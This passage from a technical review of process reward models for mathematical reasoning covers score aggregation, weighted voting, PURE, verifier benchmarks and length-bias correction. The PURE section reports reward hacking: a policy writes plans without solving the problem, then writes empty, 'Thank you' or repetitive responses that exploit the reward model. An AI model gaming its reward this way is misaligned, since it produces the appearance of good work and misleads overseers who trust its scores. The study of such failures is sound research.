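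The scoring models partly detected the missing steps. Deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a superfluous one, by 9 to 41 percentage points depending on the cell. The two kinds of deletion came from different problems, so other differences between the problems may explain part of the gap.

On the unedited solutions, the two rules gave the Qwen model nearly the same accuracy. Each rule picked a right answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH, the product was right on 372 of 500 problems and the geometric mean on 369, though the uncertainty still allows a two-point advantage for the product. The rules picked different solutions on 216 of the MATH problems, but both solutions had the right answer on 149 of these.

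Zheng, the preprint's only author, lists several limits. A changed selection isn't always a worse one. All the solutions come from one policy, and the InternLM2 models, which showed some of the largest effects, are outcome models adapted to score prefixes. In some cases the edited copy replaced the solution that a rule had originally chosen, which would force a change, but leaving out these cases gave a similar difference of 9.9 points. The archive also lacks the step scores of the edited solutions from the main test, so others can't yet try a new rule on the same cases.

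The evidence from human readers is also mixed. In 200 selected cases where the deletion led the rules to different choices, most readers preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113, preferred the product's in one, and had no preference in 84. But in 420 pairs from unedited solutions, most readers had no preference in 374. Zheng withdrew a claim that three experts had confirmed the results, because the experts' answer files turned out to be identical.

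### Voting weighted by scores

Best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring solution. *Weighted voting* adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} R_i$$

Here a<sub>i</sub> is the answer of solution i and R<sub>i</sub> is its combined score. Suppose a policy solves the pens problem six times.

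| Answer | Scores of the solutions | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 27 | 0.80, 0.70 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 36 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Best-of-N returns 25 because the PRM scored one faulty solution too high. Majority voting returns 36 because the policy often omits the discount. Weighted voting returns the right answer, 27. It reduces the effect of a single wrong score and can still reject a common wrong answer. In the AIME tests by Montgomery and colleagues, weighted voting beat both majority voting and best-of-32.

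Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Raising every score in the table to the tenth power doesn't change the ranking of the solutions, but the vote then returns 25. Taking the tenth root of the original scores instead makes the weights nearly equal, and the vote returns 36.

If every solution has ten steps, the geometric mean of a solution's step scores is the tenth root of their product. Best-of-N then picks the same solution with either rule, because taking the root doesn't change the ranking. In a weighted vote, the geometric mean brings the ratios between weights closer to 1, so the vote is more like a majority vote.

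The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numerical problems better than proofs. It also returns an answer rather than a checked argument.

### PURE and the minimum in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also has to combine step scores, because a step should get credit for what follows it. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. *PURE*, the method in *Stop Summation*, uses the minimum of those rewards instead.

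The method addresses a form of reward hacking in which the policy generates text about solving a problem without solving it. Its PRM, trained on PRM800K, gave high rewards to opening remarks about how to proceed and negative rewards to wrong calculations. The table uses invented rewards to show the effect on a version of the pens solution that starts with a plan.

| Step | Reward | Sum from this step on | PURE |
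|---|---|---|---|
| Find the full price, then subtract the discount | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| 12 × 3 = 36, and the discount is 9 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 36 − 9 = 25 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| The answer is 25 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

With the sum of step rewards, training makes the plan more likely and every calculation less likely, including the correct one. The policy can then get a positive total by writing only the plan. It can also raise the sum by adding more steps with positive rewards. With the minimum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's reward, and the steps after it get nothing. The credit for a step therefore stays within the range of the rewards, however long the solution is.

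Summing isn't a problem when the rewards are advantages under a fixed policy, because padding can't raise their total.

To use the minimum with ordinary training code, PURE multiplies each reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

$$r_t^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_t$$

The code then adds up the new rewards as usual. As the temperature τ approaches 0, only the worst step keeps its reward, and the sums match the last column of the table. The experiments use a τ of 0.1, at which the first three steps get about −0.58 and the last gets −0.05.

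Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with the sum collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The table gives the results for the minimum, using each run's best checkpoint. The last column combines PRM rewards with answer checks on a tenth of the problems.

| Base model | Before RL | Answer checks only | PURE, PRM only | PURE, PRM and some answer checks |
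|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

PRM rewards alone did about as well as answer checks, and the runs with PRM rewards needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH. Combining the two worked best for all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, 4.5 of the 5 points gained over answer checks came from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

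The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With PRM rewards alone, the same model began to exploit the PRM after about 270 updates by writing empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you". The PRM scored these highly because it scored each step without access to what came next. The minimum doesn't penalize such responses, since a response with one harmless step has no bad step to lower its score. Answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept the main run stable. Another run with answer checks but doubled PRM rewards collapsed after 365 updates, when long, repetitive responses began to pass the checks.

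## How verifiers hold up outside their training data

PURE's PRM gave a high score to "Thank you", a response unlike the solutions in PRM800K. Smaller departures from the training data can also mislead a verifier. The problems may be harder or on a different subject, such as law instead of arithmetic. The solutions may come from another policy, with different patterns and mistakes. A step's wording or length may also change without affecting its correctness. For example, "36 − 9 = 25" and "Taking the discount of 9 away from the full price of 36 leaves 25" are equally wrong and should get the same low score. Most tests change several of these things at once.

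### PRMBench and its nine categories

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs on unfamiliar mistakes in solutions to familiar problems. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce a particular kind of fault. One category instead uses alternative correct solutions by QwQ, to test whether a PRM accepts a different approach. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and found more than 92% of the changes correct.

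The score combines two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising sound ones. Random guessing gets 50.

| Category | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Average of 14 PRMs | Average of 4 proprietary models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.4 | 50.5 | 64.6 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 58.8 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 81.7 |
| False statement | 73.7 | 61.5 | 72.4 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 71.1 | 58.1 | 68.6 | 85.0 |
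| Rule that doesn't apply here | 72.2 | 56.3 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| Confident false statement | 78.6 | 64.2 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| Missing condition | 60.3 | 54.4 | 61.6 | 81.6 |
| Subtly altered statement | 71.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 82.1 |
| Alternative correct solution | 99.4 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 96.2 |

A verifier that accepts every step scores well in the last row, and several PRMs accept nearly all of them. One of the RLHFlow models accepted 95% of the sound steps but caught only 13% of the faulty ones, while GPT-4o accepted 83% and caught 58%.

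The prompted proprietary models beat the average PRM in every category, but they clearly beat Qwen's larger PRM only on redundant steps and circular reasoning. Both groups are weak at detecting missing conditions.

The low scores on redundancy partly reflect a difference in definitions. A repeated "12 × 3 = 36" is still true, so a PRM that scores correctness should accept it, but *PRMBench* counts it as a fault. Xia and colleagues' smaller classifier, which has a separate class for neutral steps, scored highest among PRMs on redundancy, at 61.0. Overall, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model tied for the highest score, 68.8, just above the Qwen PRM's 68.2. Without redundancy and circular reasoning, the Qwen PRM has the highest average over the other seven categories, 75.2, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 73.8.

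The faults are also artificial. GPT-4o inserted them into solutions that some of the PRMs were trained on, so a PRM might detect the change in style instead of the error. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) is a similar benchmark organized by reasoning pattern.

### Hard2Verify and proofs by stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used mistakes that much stronger models made naturally. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They rejected any step that relied on an earlier mistake or on a claim without enough support.

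The table compares F1 scores for finding the first error, which both benchmarks compute in the same way.

| Verifier | *ProcessBench* | *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | – | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | – | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | – | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The Qwen PRMs lost about 41 points each. Pandit and colleagues describe the result as worse than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline is too high, because a verifier has to choose among about nine steps. The drop is still large, but it doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone, because the policies are also stronger, the solutions are mostly proofs, and the grading is strict about justification. All the verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

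Weak prompted verifiers failed by accepting nearly everything. In one case, Gemini wrote that an equality held in general but proved it for only one input. A 36-billion-parameter open model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Since all three policies worked on the same problems, comparing their solutions gives some idea of the effect of the policy. Claude's mistakes were the easiest to catch and Gemini's the hardest. As a verifier, Gemini rejected 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. A verifier may therefore reject more correct steps when the writing is unfamiliar, although GPT-5's correct steps may also have been harder to follow.

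More reasoning before the verdict raised the step-level F1 of gpt-oss-20B from 59.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9% at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort verdicts gave almost no improvement, perhaps because the verdicts had the same errors. In GenPRM, by contrast, voting over critiques did help.

### VersaPRM and training beyond mathematics

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematical PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions per question, and each solution's vote was weighted by the lowest score the PRM gave to any of its steps. The last two columns show the change from majority voting in percentage points. The Qwen classifier is the one trained on PRM800K.

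| Subject | Majority voting | *Math-Shepherd* | Qwen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The benefit almost disappears in subjects that involve little calculation. In law, the gain is 0.4 points, which is less than one question out of about 145.

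To train a PRM for all 14 subjects, Zeng and colleagues sampled solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model looked for the first bad step in each solution, using the correct answer and written definitions of good and bad steps. This produced labels for about 84,000 solutions. The team checked 90 solutions by hand, agreed with 83% of the "no error" labels and 70% of the labels that marked an error, and estimated that about 75% of the dataset was labelled correctly. When the model labelled solutions without the answer and the definitions, agreement with the "no error" labels fell to 7%.

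The team then took a Llama PRM already trained on PRM800K and fine-tuned it on these labels to produce VersaPRM. In law, the abstract reports a 7.9% gain over majority voting for VersaPRM, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen classifier. VersaPRM outperformed the mathematical PRMs in every subject.

To check whether VersaPRM had merely got used to the format of MMLU-Pro questions, the team trained one PRM on only the mathematics questions and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects helped. A version of VersaPRM built on a Qwen mathematics model did worse than the one built on Llama, which the team attributes to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge.

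These results show that a PRM can learn to judge new subjects when its training data includes them, but not that it can judge subjects it has never seen. They also measure how well the PRM chooses answers rather than how well it locates errors.

### Four verifiers across many subjects

VersaPRM does not establish whether step labels are worth having outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* reused VersaPRM's data to compare four verifiers built on the same base model. Two are classifiers, an ORM and a PRM. The other two are generative versions that write a critique before giving a verdict. The generative ORM gives one verdict on the final answer, while the generative PRM follows ThinkPRM's design and stops at the first error.

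The researchers used QwQ-32B to generate the training critiques and filtered them the same way as for ThinkPRM, except that an ORM critique only had to judge correctly whether the answer was right. They tested all four verifiers on solutions from five policies.

In a preliminary test on mathematics with human step labels, the classifier PRM beat the classifier ORM in best-of-16, and both generative verifiers beat the classifiers. Across the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, however, the generative ORM was best overall, the two classifiers were about equal, and the generative PRM came last. The order was similar with two other base models. On medical and legal questions from other datasets, both generative verifiers clearly beat the classifiers.

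The paper's first explanation is that errors in step scores build up over a long solution. Let u<sub>t</sub> be the true probability that step t is correct, given that the earlier steps are, and û<sub>t</sub> the PRM's estimate. If the step scores are multiplied, the error in the logarithm of the product is a sum:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

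Here σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the step errors. The other term allows for errors that partly cancel. Only steps at most k apart can have correlated errors, and ρ limits how strongly those errors offset each other. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their total has a standard deviation of 0.2 after four steps and 0.5 after 25. A total error of 0.5 changes the product by a factor of about 1.6.

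For ORMs, the paper proves a limit that doesn't depend on length, but it assumes that the variance of an ORM's error doesn't grow with length, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem for PRMs also uses the product of the step scores, while the classifier PRM in the experiments uses the lowest step score.

A simpler version of the argument still applies when a solution is scored by its lowest step score. If a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it rejects about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 45% of correct 30-step ones.

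The measurements support this only in part. Both PRMs became much worse at judging outcomes as solutions got longer. Across subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller where solutions were longer, with a correlation of −0.61. For the classifier PRM, which the theorem also covers, the correlation was practically zero (−0.06).

The team also tested the verifiers on *ProcessBench* solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which the paper treats as recoveries from mistakes. The PRMs usually rejected them, and the ORMs did better. However, some of these solutions may contain errors that cancel out, and a PRM is right to reject those. The theorem doesn't cover any of these solutions, since it assumes that a correct last step means every earlier step was correct.

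The team also attributes the generative PRM's last place to the filtering of its training data. The filter removed critiques whose step verdicts disagreed with the labels, and a critique of a long solution has more verdicts that can disagree. Filtering left 94,156 critiques for the generative PRM and 171,780 for the generative ORM, and the PRM's set contained too few long solutions. Label noise alone doesn't explain the result, because the generative PRM was fairly robust when the team randomly flipped PRM800K step labels, while the classifier PRM got much worse.

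The Wasserstein distance measures this mismatch as the average amount by which solution lengths in the training set would have to shift to match those in the test. It was 3.08 for the generative PRM and 0.53 for the generative ORM. The generative PRM tended to gain less in subjects with a larger mismatch. But relabelling the steps with a stronger model or relaxing the filter barely reduced the mismatch and didn't improve the results, so it remains unproven that the mismatch explains the smaller gains.

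The comparison is good evidence against using a generative PRM trained on cheap labels to choose answers in many subjects, but much weaker evidence against step-level scoring in general. The ORMs learned from exact answer labels, while the PRMs learned from step labels that were faulty in roughly a quarter of the solutions. The tests outside mathematics also measured only whether the final answer was right, which is what an ORM learns to predict. A fair test of step scoring would need reliable human step labels in law or medicine, for both training and testing. The generative ORM was also over 100 times slower than either classifier because it writes critiques.

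### Longer steps and higher scores

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened steps without changing their meaning, either by repeating parts of them or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in more words. The PRM tended to give the longer versions higher scores. This *length bias* concerns the number of words in a step and is separate from the product rule's penalty on solutions with more steps.

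Their correction is *counterfactual*, meaning that it asks what score the step would get from its length alone, without its actual content, and subtracts that from the PRM's score. Nobody can observe such a step, so a second network, the bias estimator, approximates this part of the score. Random noise in the estimator's input blurs the meaning of the step so that the estimator relies more on superficial features. The corrected score is

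$$r^{*} = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha \ell$$

where r is the PRM's score, b the estimator's output and ℓ the number of tokens. The constants c and α set the strength of the correction. The last term works on its own as a simple length penalty. If a 10-token step scores 0.80 and a 110-token version scores 0.90, an α of 0.001 brings both to 0.79.

Zheng and colleagues train the two networks together with the loss

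$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_r \rho_r^2 - \lambda_b \rho_b^2$$

The cross-entropy term L<sub>CE</sub> fits the product rσ(b) to the correctness labels. Training also weakens ρ<sub>r</sub>, the correlation between r and step length, and strengthens ρ<sub>b</sub>, the correlation between b and step length. The weights λ<sub>r</sub> and λ<sub>b</sub> control the strength of these two effects.

The formula doesn't guarantee a correction in the right direction. Its first two terms equal (r − c)σ(b), so a larger b raises the score of any step with r above c. The loss also rewards a negative correlation between b and length as much as a positive one. And length can be a legitimate clue, since a very short step may leave out necessary reasoning. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

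The table shows best-of-16 accuracy with an ordinary PRM and with CoLD, along with the average length of the chosen solutions.

| Policy | MATH, PRM | MATH, CoLD | GSM-Plus, PRM | GSM-Plus, CoLD | Length, PRM | Length, CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 44.8 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 440 | 258 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0 | 37.2 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 445 | 308 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4 | 31.4 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 350 | 276 |

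CoLD chose much shorter solutions and was at least as accurate in every case, but accuracy rose substantially only for Llama. A preference for short solutions could raise accuracy by itself if wrong solutions tend to be longer. But the simple length penalty made Llama's chosen MATH solutions 11% shorter without improving accuracy, so CoLD probably does more than favor short solutions. The more direct evidence is that original and lengthened steps received similar scores after the correction.

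The estimator also works with an existing PRM without retraining it. With a Qwen2.5-Math PRM, it raised accuracy on Llama's MATH solutions from 45.0% to 49.0%. Adding CoLD to VersaPRM improved accuracy and shortened the chosen solutions in all six groups of MMLU-Pro subjects tested.

Such biases matter more in training, because optimising directly against a PRM can raise the scores it gives without improving the reasoning. Zheng and colleagues added CoLD to ReasonFlux-PRM and used the corrected rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It solved more MATH problems and wrote shorter solutions than when trained with the uncorrected rewards.
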